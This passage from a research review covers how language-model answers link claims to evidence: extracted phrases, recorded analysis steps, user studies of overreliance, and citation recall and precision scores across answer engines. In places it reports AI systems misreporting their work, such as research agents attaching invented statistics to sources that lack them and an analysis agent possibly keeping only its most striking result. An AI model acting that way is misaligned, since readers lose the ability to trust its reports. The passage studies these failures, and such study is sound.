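A model can also collect its evidence before it writes the response. In *CoTAR*, Berchansky, Fleischer and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 first copy relevant phrases from each passage, write sentences on how each passage helped to answer the question, or just name the relevant passages. It then wrote a response with citations to phrases, sentences or whole passages. Copying phrases raised the average quality score for phrase citations from 77.8 to 81.9, and writing sentences raised the score for sentence citations from 75.8 to 79.1. For citations to whole passages, all three kinds of preparation slightly lowered the score.

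Phrase citations are supposed to copy the source exactly. When GPT-4 copied out the phrases before writing its response, the share of exact copies rose from 81% to 90%. This order also makes it more plausible than in post-hoc matching that the extracts influenced the response, because they are in the model's context when it writes. It doesn't prove influence, since the model could have settled on an answer first and then picked extracts to suit it.

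*Look as You Think* (Liu, Luo et al., 2026) extends this to images of document pages with a format called Chain-of-Evidence. Each reasoning step that refers to something on a page comes with the page number and the coordinates of a box around it. Steps that only calculate or conclude do not need a box. A reader can check the other steps by looking inside their boxes. In one example, to find how many patients took part in a study, the model goes from a section heading to a sentence that mentions a table, then to the table, and finally to the rows for 204 men and 27 women, which it adds to get 231.

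To teach a model this format, Liu and colleagues first trained it on a small set of examples by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, after checking the boxes by hand and discarding about 70% of the examples. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts and training favors those with a higher reward. The part of the reward for evidence at each step is:

R = ½ × [1(S ≥ τ) + 1(I ≤ δ)] × 1(A ≥ ε)

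Here 1(·) equals 1 if the condition in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. S is the lowest similarity between any step's text and the contents of its box, I is the largest overlap between any two boxes, and A is a score for the final answer. The Greek letters are thresholds. The overlap condition prevents a model from passing the similarity test by using one good box for every step. The last factor removes the reward if the answer is too far from the correct one.

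Across four tests, the share of final boxes that overlapped sufficiently with the benchmark's reference box rose by 47 percentage points on average, and the share of correct answers rose by about 8 points. The untrained model placed only 1% to 6% of boxes correctly, so part of the first gain probably comes from learning to do the task at all. The benchmark has a reference only for the final box. For the earlier steps, training relied on similarity, which has the weakness Sinha found. A box around the right table could score well even if the model had misread a number in it.

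### Recording provenance during the work

When the response reports a calculation, a system can avoid much of this guesswork by keeping a record as it calculates. Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, built such a system for clickstreams, which record the pages people visit on a website, in order. They start from a real chat, simplified for the paper, in which someone asks Google's Gemini where an online shop is losing its international mobile customers. Gemini writes and runs code, then answers that the main drop-off in South Africa comes between adding an item to the cart and starting to check out, "where 31.30% of users abandon their sessions".

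The 31.3% is ambiguous because the sentence does not make clear which users it is a percentage of. In the code, 67.3% of South African mobile sessions added something to the cart and 36% reached the checkout. The 31.3% is the difference between these figures, so it is a share of all South African mobile sessions. Among sessions that added something to the cart, about 46.5% (31.3 ÷ 67.3) left before the checkout. A manager who mistook 31.3% for this share would seriously underestimate the problem. The information is in the code, but in separate places, and the manager in the example does not program.

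In Law and colleagues' system, an AI agent (a language model that can call other programs, or tools) does the analysis in a *reference table*. Its tools can add, change or remove rows, columns and filters. Each row defines a group of sessions, such as those on mobile devices, and each column defines a calculation for every group. When the agent adds a column, a program does the calculation and stores the steps and results in the cells. Each cell, and each value inside it, has its own ID. Law and colleagues based the available operations on earlier research and on two months of weekly meetings with an analyst who had more than ten years' experience.

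For the South African example, the agent adds a row for mobile sessions, filters it by country, and adds a column for a sequence of four events: viewing a page, adding to the cart, checking out and buying. This produces a single cell. In its response, the agent wraps "31.30%" in a tag that contains the ID of the cart figure, a minus sign and the ID of the checkout figure. Hovering over the number shows both filters, the four events, the two percentages and the subtraction, so a reader can tell who the users are without any code.

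A cell in this table is stronger evidence than a matched text, because a filter appears in the cell only if the agent called the tool that applies it, whereas a language model can write that it filtered the data by country without having done so. Anyone with the data could repeat the steps and check the 67.3%. The record is also some evidence of influence, because the tools returned these figures before the agent wrote the sentence, and the agent would be very unlikely to guess them. Testing this influence directly would still require changing a returned figure and checking whether the sentence changes.

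The record does not prove that the agent chose the right steps. The agent could define the group wrongly or leave out a filter, and the table would accurately record the wrong analysis. The agent could also tag a claim with the wrong cell, since the model writes the tags. Because the agent can delete and overwrite rows, the final table may not show that the agent tried several analyses and kept the most striking one.

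A tag may also cover too little of the sentence. In the example, it covers "31.30%" but not the claim that this is the *main* drop-off, so the reader can use the link to confirm the number but has to judge the claim without it. If all the sessions began with a page view, 32.7% of them ended before anything went into the cart, which is slightly more than the 31.3% lost at the cart. The cart is the worse point only as a share of the shoppers who reached each step, since 46.5% of them left at the cart and 32.7% at the earlier step.

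Law and colleagues also built a fact-checking version, in which a second agent analyzes the data again to test existing claims. Its record can support or contradict a claim, but it does not show how the original author arrived at it. *GenerationPrograms* (2025) uses recorded steps similarly for ordinary text. It writes a program that rebuilds an existing answer from source sentences, and takes the citations from the record of the program's run. Scored against human annotations, it reached 47.4 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missing and extra citations, while the next-best method, prompting a language model, reached 7.8. However, the record shows one way to produce the answer, which may not be how its author wrote it.

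### How people rated claims with recorded provenance

Law and colleagues tested their links in two online experiments, each with 90 people whose jobs involved data analysis. Each experiment had three groups of 30, and each person rated ten statements about an online shop. One group saw only the statements, another also saw Python code and its output, and the third saw a panel with the recorded steps. All ten statements were correct in the first experiment. In the second, four were wrong. Two of these misreported a result, for example by turning "1,844 times higher" into "over 2,000 times higher", and two came from analyses with a missing filter. The table gives average ratings on a scale from −3 to +3.

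| Experiment and question | No explanation | Code | Recorded steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Accuracy of correct statements | 0.93 | 2.44 | 2.55 |
| 1: Reliability of the chatbot | 1.10 | 2.40 | 2.60 |
| 1: Understanding of its steps | 1.00 | 1.47 | 2.40 |
| 2: Accuracy of correct statements | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| 2: Accuracy of incorrect statements | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |
| 2: Reliability of the chatbot | 1.37 | 1.80 | 0.77 |
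| 2: Understanding of its steps | 0.97 | 1.90 | 1.77 |

For correct statements, code raised the accuracy ratings about as much as the recorded steps did. Ratings with either were far higher than with no explanation (p < 0.001), and the two did not differ significantly in either experiment (p = 0.33 and p = 0.12). However, 17 of the 30 people who saw code in the first experiment were beginners or had no programming experience, so some of them may have found the code reassuring without being able to check it. In the first experiment, the recorded steps gave people a better sense of understanding the analysis than code did (p = 0.033), but this difference was not significant in the second (p = 0.32).

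People with the recorded steps rated incorrect statements 2.2 points lower than people with code did, and 3.8 points lower than people with no explanation did (both p < 0.001). But Law and colleagues had also marked the errors in red for this group, in both the statement and the panel, and did not do so for the code. They placed the marks themselves, so every mark was right and no error went unmarked, which a real fact-checking agent could not guarantee. The experiment shows that people respond to accurate warnings next to the relevant evidence. Measuring how many errors people would find from the recorded steps alone would require a group that saw the same panel without the red marks.

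## What links do to readers' judgement

A useful link should make readers more likely to accept a right answer and to reject a wrong one. A study can test both effects only if it shows people both right and wrong answers, as Law and colleagues did in their second experiment. Accepting a wrong answer from an AI system is a form of *overreliance*. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also uses the word for handing an AI system a decision it should not make.

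Studies of links measure four outcomes: accuracy (how often people judge an answer correctly), the trust they report in a questionnaire, their behavior (what they open, edit or adopt), and the time they take. Hippo's ratings covered confidence and control but not whether anyone's judgment was correct. Accuracy also needs separate figures for right and wrong answers, because a reader can get a perfect score on one kind by accepting or rejecting everything.

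### Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

Highlights can make checking faster but less reliable. In *HoT* (Highlighted Chain of Thought), Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) prompted models to repeat a question with tags around its key facts, then write a solution with matching tags around the phrases that use those facts. A program turns the tags into colors. In one question, a woman has 8 sapphires and trades 3 of them for two rubies, and the colors show where the solution uses each of these facts.

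Nguyen and colleagues asked 63 students to judge ten solutions each, with at most two minutes per solution. The questions tested arithmetic and reading comprehension, and half of the solutions in the pool were wrong. One group saw solutions with highlights, and the other saw solutions from the same pool with the highlights removed.

| Measure | No highlights | Highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that students accepted | 78.8% | 84.5% |
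| Wrong answers that students accepted | 27.8% | 45.2% |
| Average time per answer | 62.4 s | 47.3 s |

With highlights, students accepted more right answers and more wrong ones, but the increase was three times as large for wrong answers. The gap between the two acceptance rates, a rough measure of how well students could tell right from wrong, shrank from 51 points to 39. Some of the time saved may have come from students checking less, so it is a doubtful benefit.

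Accuracy varied widely between students. If the two groups were about the same size, the increase for wrong answers is roughly 2.6 times its standard error (the uncertainty from testing a limited number of people), while the increase for right answers is smaller than its standard error. So the evidence that highlights did harm is stronger than the evidence that they helped.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that models are right much more than half the time, so a small gain in readers' accuracy on right answers can outweigh a large loss on wrong ones. On their figures, highlights raise overall accuracy only if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. If it is right 95% of the time, highlights raise readers' overall accuracy from 78.5% to 83.0%. But of the 50 wrong answers in every 1,000, readers would accept about 23 with highlights and 14 without them. The gain in overall accuracy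 could justify those extra errors for homework, but not for drug doses.

The highlights could not reveal a calculation error. A solution that claimed 8 − 3 = 6 would have the same colors as a correct one, because the colors only match facts in the solution to facts in the question. A reader who takes the colors as a sign that someone has checked the solution is treating a match as support.

Links to outside sources did better in an experiment that Kim, Vaughan and colleagues reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). They gave 308 people difficult factual questions and answers from a fictional model called Theta. They varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with clickable sources. An explanation here means the supporting details a chatbot usually adds to an answer, whether or not they reflect how it reached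 that answer.

Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on wrong ones. Participants' confidence rose with either explanations or sources, and they were less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

Kim and colleagues also found less overreliance when an explanation contradicted itself. But only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so, and the contradictions arose naturally when the researchers generated the answers, so people may have doubted those three answers for other reasons too. The result does fit what 16 people said while using ChatGPT in a preliminary study, where they treated inconsistencies as a sign of unreliability.

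### Whether readers open the evidence

Warren and colleagues report that participants in the Theta experiment clicked on at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time. They suggest that the sources may have helped mainly by looking credible, but credibility alone should have made people accept more wrong answers, and they accepted fewer. More likely, the minority who clicked often changed their minds. The researchers had vetted the sources for correct information, which makes them more dependable than citations in ordinary use, so anyone who opened one after a wrong answer had a good chance of finding the error.

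People opened evidence much more often in Warren and colleagues' own experiment, which displayed the evidence in the same window as the answer. The researchers recruited 208 people online and showed each eight claims from fact-checking websites. Each claim came with an AI verdict of true or false, a certainty score and two evidence documents that opened with a click. Participants had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. Of the participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any.

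The readers used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the incorrect ones. The documents could be very informative. For example, one claim stated that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build, and a document quoted an estimate that one at a good site could do so within three years.

Some participants also received a written explanation of the verdict or of the AI system's uncertainty. This made no significant difference to how often they used the verdicts, but only 55% to 57% of those who received an explanation opened all the documents, compared with 83% of those who didn't. Apparently some readers treated the explanation as a substitute for the evidence.

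Everyone in this experiment could open the documents, so it does not show how people would have done without them. The task may also partly explain the higher opening rate, since it asked people to evaluate an AI verdict and told them the evidence was reasonably reliable. Convenience probably raised the rate too, but the comparison with the Theta experiment cannot show by how much.

Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Gradients*, tried to make checking easier by dividing it into small steps. They built their design on OpenSciLM, a tool that answers research questions with citations to scientific papers. It works as follows:

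1. The reader clicks a cited sentence, and the system splits it into separate claims.
2. The reader picks a claim and sees how many excerpts support or contradict it. The display also separates papers that report their own evidence from papers that cite someone else's.
3. The reader opens the list of excerpts.
4. The reader opens an excerpt in the original paper, where the system highlights it and explains how it relates to the claim.
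5. If an excerpt cites another paper, the reader can expand it to see relevant excerpts from that paper.

The system collects excerpts from every paper that the answer cites, including those cited for other sentences. This is sensible because a model is unlikely to cite contradicting evidence next to its claim.

Fifteen graduate and medical students tried this design and a comparison system that showed the same answers alongside ChatDOC, a chatbot for questions about documents. They had ten minutes with each to examine one claim, about either recommendation algorithms or ChatGPT's effect on the diversity of ideas. They then rewrote the claim from memory to reflect the evidence. A grader who did not know which system they had used scored the rewritten claims an average of 4.00 with the gradients and 2.87 with ChatDOC. Claims rewritten with the gradients were also more specific and more faithful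 to the evidence, and these differences remained significant after correcting for multiple tests.

Participants opened excerpts in their original papers a median of 20 times with the gradients, while they opened a median of two papers with ChatDOC. One participant felt that the chatbot's answers had "funneled me into agreement". Eight participants included both supporting and contradicting evidence in a rewrite, six of them with the gradients.

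The gradients had an even larger advantage on a memory test, with 51.3% correct answers against 17.3% for ChatDOC, but the comparison was unfair. Kambhamettu and colleagues chose the test items by going through the gradient interface, a bias they acknowledge. "I don't recall" also counted as wrong, and people gave that response to 60% of the items after using ChatDOC. When they answered yes or no, they were right only about 43% of the time, which suggests that many had never seen the evidence. The rewritten claims are much better evidence of what people learned.

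The links contained errors. A reviewer with experience in the subject checked the 113 excerpts that participants might see and agreed with every contradiction the system had labeled. But of the excerpts the reviewer considered supporting, the system had labeled only 73.5% that way. The system was also too slow for everyday use, and the researchers had to find some papers by hand. The study therefore shows how the design might perform with more preparation than current answer engines could do.

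### When trust falls but behavior does not change

A display can make people more skeptical without changing what they do. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits a chatbot's answer and its source papers into claims and matches them. Clicking a claim in the answer highlights the matching claim in a paper, together with its evidence. The system flags evidence in the answer that it cannot match. Red cards show relevant claims from the papers that the answer left out, and a bar shows how many the answer included.

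Twenty-six NASA researchers used both PaperTrail and a simpler interface that showed the original source text when they clicked on a sentence. They worked with four papers about Mars exploration and edited a draft written by a language model in each of two tasks. One draft, about 300 words long, compared the papers, and the other defended one of them against likely criticism.

| Measure | Simpler interface | PaperTrail | p-value |
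|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the language model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
| Reliance on the draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.313 |
| Confidence in the edits and final text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.525 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.026 |

Trust fell with PaperTrail, but people kept about as much of the draft as before, as measured by the reliance score. This score is 1 minus the number of word changes divided by the length of the longer version, with very common words left out, so an untouched draft scores 1.

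Lack of time was part of the problem. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggested about 20 minutes per task, and the system took around 90 seconds on average to respond to a query. More than half of the participants mentioned a lack of time, and one admitted to depending on the AI more because of it. The researchers excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished the study for rushing, entering gibberish or reporting that delays had kept them from engaging with the information. The remaining participants may therefore have been more patient than typical users.

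The links were also unlikely to affect the editing much, because PaperTrail marked claims in the chatbot's answers while participants edited a separate draft. To fix an error, they had to think of a question that would expose it, check the annotated answer and then change the draft. Marking the draft itself would have tested more directly whether warnings change what people write.

The reliance score also counts edits regardless of whether they improve the draft. Someone who corrected only the one serious mistake in a draft would appear almost completely reliant, and far less independent than someone who needlessly rewrote every sentence. The study doesn't show that the loss of trust was deserved, either. A short answer has to leave things out, and red cards could make readers distrust an answer even when its omissions were reasonable.

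### Links within displayed reasoning

When the linked text is the model's own reasoning, readers may want to find a mistake in it or just follow what the model did. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested whether displays help people find mistakes. Each of 125 participants judged ten solutions to school math problems, shown in one of four formats. Most solutions contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step or a wrong unit conversion, and participants who thought a solution was wrong had to identify the faulty step.

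Participants were right 73.5% of the time with ordinary text and took an average of 64.7 seconds per solution. A format with colored highlights that revealed one step at a time raised accuracy to 80.6%, and a code-like format raised it to 82.5%. A graph that showed each value as a node and connected the nodes by the operations between them had the highest accuracy, 85.6%, with an average time of 57.9 seconds.

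The pool held 450 wrong solutions and 50 correct ones. If participants saw a similar mix, someone who called every solution wrong would have been right about 90% of the time without reading any of them. The experiment is a good test of whether the graph helps people find errors, but it shows little about whether the graph also helps them accept correct solutions.

The graph's advantage makes sense because its lines pass through the calculations where errors occur. In the heat pump example, a reader could follow lines from the purchase price and the electricity cost to the ten-year total in N2 and check the addition there. A single link from S1 (B costs about $1,000 less over ten years) to N3 (B is $1,000 cheaper) leaves out those figures and the addition.

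*RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) examined how well people understood what a model did. The system divides reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 into phases, such as defining the problem and checking a first solution. A program numbers the lines, and a second language model groups them by number, then labels and summarizes each group. The program then copies in the original lines, so the second model cannot change their wording. Users can view the result as expandable blocks or as a timeline.

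Eighteen people each used the blocks, the timeline and the plain trace, with a different problem each time and no time limit. Their summaries of the model's strategy had a median score of 1.5 out of 2 with either the blocks or the timeline, and 1.0 with the plain trace. They reported a significantly lower workload with the blocks than with the plain trace, but there was no significant difference in time. Only 8 of the 18 correctly found the point where the model became confident in its answer when they used the timeline, compared with 11 for the plain trace and 13 for the blocks.

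Participants did not get better at judging whether the final answer was correct, but they had little room to improve. They got 17 out of 18 right with the plain trace, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. One problem was to find the number of years between two events in a short passage, which most participants could work out themselves. Felder and colleagues note that their system does not address whether a trace accurately reflects the model's processes, so a reader could understand a trace well and still be wrong about what caused the answer.

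*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a system that tries to find the errors for the reader. It splits a trace into sentences and asks a language model which earlier sentences each one depends on. It then checks factual claims through a web search and uses a logic program to test whether conclusions follow from their premises. The display marks suspected errors in red and draws lines from each one to the later steps that depend on it.

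These lines can help readers find a mistake. One participant, a math student, followed them back from a wrong answer to a step where the model needed to borrow one from the thousands but did not reduce the thousands digit. Another participant found a baseball statistic that the model had first qualified with "but I'm not sure" and later treated as fact. A reader given a link only to the later statement would not have seen that doubt.

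In interviews, 16 people gave ReasonDiag an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors and 6.00 for judging correctness. But the study had no comparison system, and the ratings do not measure how many errors people found. In a test on 13 traces, the detector caught an average of 80% of the faulty sentences, but only about 31% of the sentences it flagged were faulty. Chen and colleagues prefer this balance because readers can dismiss a false alarm but may never notice a missed error. However, with so many false alarms, readers may start to ignore the correct warnings too.

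### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they showed people different answers. In Zhou and colleagues' pool, 90% of the solutions were wrong, so a display that makes readers suspicious of everything would do well. A display that makes readers accept everything would do well with a model that is nearly always right. Comparing how often readers accept right answers with how often they accept wrong ones avoids this problem, and Nguyen and colleagues' data allow that comparison. ReTrace's answers were too easy to judge for any display to make much difference.

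It also matters whether the linked text can expose an error. In the Theta experiment, the sources contained correct information that readers could compare with a wrong answer. The highlights that Nguyen and colleagues tested linked only to the question, which is the same whether the calculation is right or wrong. Zhou and colleagues also used matching colors, but in a format that improved accuracy, so the colors were not necessarily the problem. Their format showed one step at a time and asked participants to identify the faulty step, which may have made them check the work more closely.

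Time pressure seems to explain the PaperTrail result better than the highlighting result. Nguyen and colleagues allowed two minutes per answer, but students took about one minute without highlights and less with them. Most students probably stopped because they felt sure enough.

Finally, extra information makes checking easier only if readers can find what they need. PaperTrail and Attribution Gradients both split answers into claims and offered much more evidence than an ordinary citation. But some PaperTrail users found the screen cluttered, while Attribution Gradients revealed evidence gradually and gave each person a single claim to examine. The tasks also differed, which may explain some of this contrast.

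### Design choices that the results favor

The evidence best supports linking a sentence to text that could show it to be wrong, and making contradictions as visible as support. The Theta experiment gives the strongest evidence for this because it was large and included both right and wrong answers. The gradient study also supports it, but had only 15 participants. For reasoning, the equivalent is to show the premises and calculation behind a conclusion as well as the conclusion.

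Evidence should also open next to the sentence, preferably with the relevant passage highlighted. Participants in Warren and colleagues' study often opened evidence presented this way, though no study here compared the same evidence inside and outside the window. Warnings should appear in the text the reader is about to use; PaperTrail did not put them there. They should also be accurate enough to be worth checking, as the hand-placed red marks in Law and colleagues' experiment were.

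Showing evidence before the answer is a more tentative idea. In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) first watched five people check answers about food and health in an ordinary chat window with tables of evidence. Some fixed on the answer early or trusted the evidence too readily because it looked well organized. The researchers' new system shows a summary of the evidence first and reveals the answer afterwards. Six people with food-science experience tried it, and some inspected the evidence before revealing the answer, but the study had no comparison group. The study also found that, however the screen is arranged, readers can't notice that a fact is missing if it is in neither the retrieved evidence nor their own knowledge.

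Designers should test whether their links help by including wrong answers and some wrong links. Kambhamettu and colleagues leave open how misclassified evidence affects readers' conclusions and whether readers notice it. Until someone measures this, designers can't rule out that links that help when carefully prepared will do harm when a less reliable system produces them.

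## Scoring whether linked text supports the sentence

Researchers check how often a system's links are right by comparing each sentence in a sample of its answers with the text it cites. This measures citation correctness, so a model can still get full marks if it wrote a sentence from memory and then attached a passage that supports it.

The share of correct links is an incomplete measure, because a system that linked one safe sentence correctly and left nineteen others without links would score 100%. Many benchmarks therefore report one score for the sentences and another for the citations.

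### Citation recall and precision

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) sets out definitions that many later studies use or adapt. In its benchmark, ALCE, a system answers questions from a large collection of 100-word passages and can cite up to three passages per sentence.

*Citation recall* is the share of sentences that their citations fully support. A sentence scores 1 if it has at least one citation and the cited passages, joined together, entail it, and 0 otherwise.

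*Citation precision* is the share of citations that count as relevant. A citation scores 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. It is irrelevant only if both of these conditions hold:

- The cited passage does not support the sentence on its own.
- The sentence's other citations support it without that passage.

In the heat pump example, suppose that S1 and S2 each cite P1, P2 and P3. S1 (B costs about $1,000 less over ten years) needs all three passages, so it scores 1 for recall and all its citations are relevant. S2 (B uses 1,000 kWh less a year) also scores 1, but it follows from P1 and P2 alone. P3 gives only the price of electricity, so it meets both conditions for being irrelevant to S2. S3 (both pumps are quiet) cites nothing, so it scores 0.

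Recall = (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 2/3

Precision = (3 + 2) / 6 = 5/6

S3 lowers recall but has no effect on precision, because it has no citations to judge.

The rule deliberately allows some redundancy. Gao and colleagues point out that people often cite extra sources to be more convincing, and that readers may want several for topics such as medical advice. But the rule treats redundancy inconsistently. If one passage stated S2 outright, a system could cite three copies of it without losing precision. If supporting S2 instead took both P1 and P2, and the system cited them plus a copy of P1, both copies of P1 would count as irrelevant, because neither supports S2 alone and removing either one leaves S2 supported. Precision for that sentence would fall to 1/3.

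A system can also get nearly perfect citation scores by copying the top search result and citing it. ALCE therefore scores the answer's fluency and correctness separately.

### How the rules change the score

ALCE gives no credit for partial support, but a track at TREC, a long-running series of evaluations by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does. Its organizers gave each citation 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025, *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*). They had the budget to check only the first passage that each sentence cited, so this method can miss support that comes from several passages together.

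*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) checks every sentence against every source, one pair at a time. Its *citation accuracy* is the share of citations whose source, by itself, supports the sentence.

The table shows all three methods applied to the same heat pump answer. For TREC, P1 is assumed to get half marks from the judge for S1 and S2, though a stricter judge might give it none.

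| Method | Score for sentences | Score for citations |
|---|---|---|
| ALCE: all cited passages together | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| TREC: first cited passage, half marks for partial support | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| DeepTRACE: each source separately | 0 | 0 |

DeepTRACE gives zero because no single passage contains both pumps' figures. If all three facts were on one web page and the system cited that page, S1 and S2 would pass under every method. A sentence passes more easily when the cited unit is larger, but the reader then has more text to search.

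Sentence length also affects the score. If the model had joined S1, S2 and S3 into one sentence with the same three citations, that sentence would score 0 for both recall and precision under ALCE, because the passages contain nothing about noise.

The choice of definition and unit also affects the scores of real models. Berchansky and colleagues used the harmonic mean of ALCE's recall and precision as a single score. Without preparatory reasoning, GPT-4 scored 77.1 out of 100 when it cited phrases, 82.8 when it cited sentences and 75.4 when it cited passages. In *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-3.5 Turbo had a citation precision of 39.5% by ALCE's definition and 72.3% by the paper's own, while recall hardly changed. Published scores are therefore comparable only if the researchers used the same definition and units.

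### Who decides whether a passage supports a sentence

Gao and colleagues scored citations with TRUE, an entailment model with 11 billion parameters. It agreed with human annotators on 85.1% of recall judgments and 77.6% of precision judgments. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.70 for recall and 0.53 for precision. Agreement was lower on precision partly because TRUE outputs only yes or no, whereas the annotators could accept a citation that gave partial support.

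An automatic judge's errors on single sentences can cancel out in an average. On one set of questions, ChatGPT's citation recall was 74.7% according to the annotators and 75.3% according to TRUE. But the errors no longer cancelled out when the researchers generated four answers to each question and kept the one that TRUE scored highest. TRUE's figure rose to 83.9%, while the annotators' rose only to 79.3%. Almost half of the apparent improvement came from picking answers that TRUE overrated. Training a system to score well with an automatic judge will probably cause a similar problem, so it is better to test the result with a different judge.

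Many recent studies prompt a language model to judge whether a passage supports a sentence. Thakur and colleagues compared GPT-4o with trained NIST assessors on 6,742 pairs of sentences and passages. GPT-4o and the assessors gave the same label to 56% of the pairs. About 34% would match by chance, given how often each used each label, so kappa is roughly 0.33. The assessors chose "no support" for 35% of the pairs and GPT-4o for only 18%. In many of the disputed cases, GPT-4o labeled the passage as partial support and the assessor chose "no support".

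The assessors were not always right. Another person reviewed 537 pairs on which GPT-4o and an assessor had disagreed. For pairs that the assessors had labeled from scratch, this reviewer sided with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31%. Some assessors had overlooked a supporting statement in the middle of a passage, and others seemed to rely on what they already knew about the topic. GPT-4o made different mistakes, such as treating security specialists as police or ignoring the end of a sentence.

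On a separate set of questions, assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. The label may have helped them notice relevant text, but they may also have deferred to it, so this agreement is weaker evidence that GPT-4o was right.

Newer judges seem to do better. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026), pairs of graduate students sorted 50 sentences into six categories, such as "hallucination" and "insufficient citations", taking about ten minutes per sentence. The students agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.71, and GPT-5 mini, working through a series of prompts, agreed with their final labels at 0.62. The sample was small, though, and came from only one system.

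Automatic judges are more dependable for ranking systems than for judging single links. GPT-4o ranked the TREC systems much as the assessors did, despite disagreements about individual pairs. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern for the open model GPT-OSS 120B, with close agreement on the ranking and much more scatter on individual questions. A developer can reasonably use such a judge to choose between two systems, but a "verified" mark beside one sentence gives a reader much weaker evidence.

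### How accurate citations are in recent systems

Venkit and colleagues tested public answer engines and deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report with citations. They put 303 questions to nine systems and recorded the results in August 2025. Among the deep research modes, citation accuracy was 79% for GPT-5, 72% for YouChat, 62% for Copilot and 58% for Perplexity. The paper gives Gemini's accuracy as 50% in one place and 40% in another.

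GPT-5 with ordinary web search scored 31%, less than half its score in deep research mode, so the system around a model can apparently matter as much as the model. GPT-5 was also the default judge, and its verdicts correlated with human labels at 0.62 on 100 pairs. It may have favored its own answers, but that would not explain why one version of GPT-5 came first and another last among these six systems.

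In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as research agents. For each citation, they checked whether the link opened, whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Link works | Same topic | Supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
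| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

These links nearly always lead to a working page on the right topic, but for three of the five models, the page failed to support the sentence more than half the time.

When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls (mostly searches and page visits) from 2 to 150, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages. The researchers suspect that the models mix up facts when they have too many sources.

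The scoring method may explain part of the fall. It evaluates each source separately, so it penalizes sentences that combine several sources, and an agent that searches more probably writes more of these. It also applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, though the citation may apply to only some of them. The sample size is also uncertain, because the paper reports 130 questions, but success rates such as 16.7% and 83.3% are impossible with 130 and would fit 30.

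Hirsch and colleagues took the sentences that needed a citation and measured recall, the share adequately supported by their citations. They tested three leading open-source systems on 20 research tasks. Nvidia's AI-Q scored 58.7%, MS-Agent 28.5% and TrajectoryKit 7.1%. In these systems, several AI agents search, take notes and pass them to an orchestrator, which assembles the report. The researchers traced each error to the agent that introduced it.

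Low scores had different causes in different systems. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors began with the orchestrator. About 30% of the orchestrator's errors were claims its notes did not support, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations. MS-Agent sometimes cited the ID of an internal note instead of a web page. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of the errors were unsupported claims, often a precise statistic attached to a source that did not contain it. An invented statistic is much worse for a reader than a missing citation, but both lower recall by the same amount.

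Some of these errors may be easy to reduce. In a larger test on 50 questions, the researchers added one line telling AI-Q's orchestrator not to use information without citations. Recall rose from 64.5% to 69.6% and precision from 87.6% to 91.0%, with no loss in report quality. The standard errors on recall were between 3 and 4 points, so chance could explain some of the gain.

Other benchmarks give higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that citation accuracy on DeepResearch Bench ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On DRACO, which uses tasks from real Perplexity users, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The tasks and definitions differ so much that no single percentage describes citations in general. Newer models have replaced most of those tested, so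 the exact figures are probably out of date. But the gap between how often cited text is on topic and how often it supports the sentence is large enough that developers should measure it in any new system.

### Scoring links to reasoning nodes

The same calculation works for reasoning nodes. Suppose Hippo linked S1 and S2 to N3 (B is $1,000 cheaper) and S3 to N4 (noise may matter to the user). Only S1's linked node supports its sentence, so recall and precision are both 1/3.

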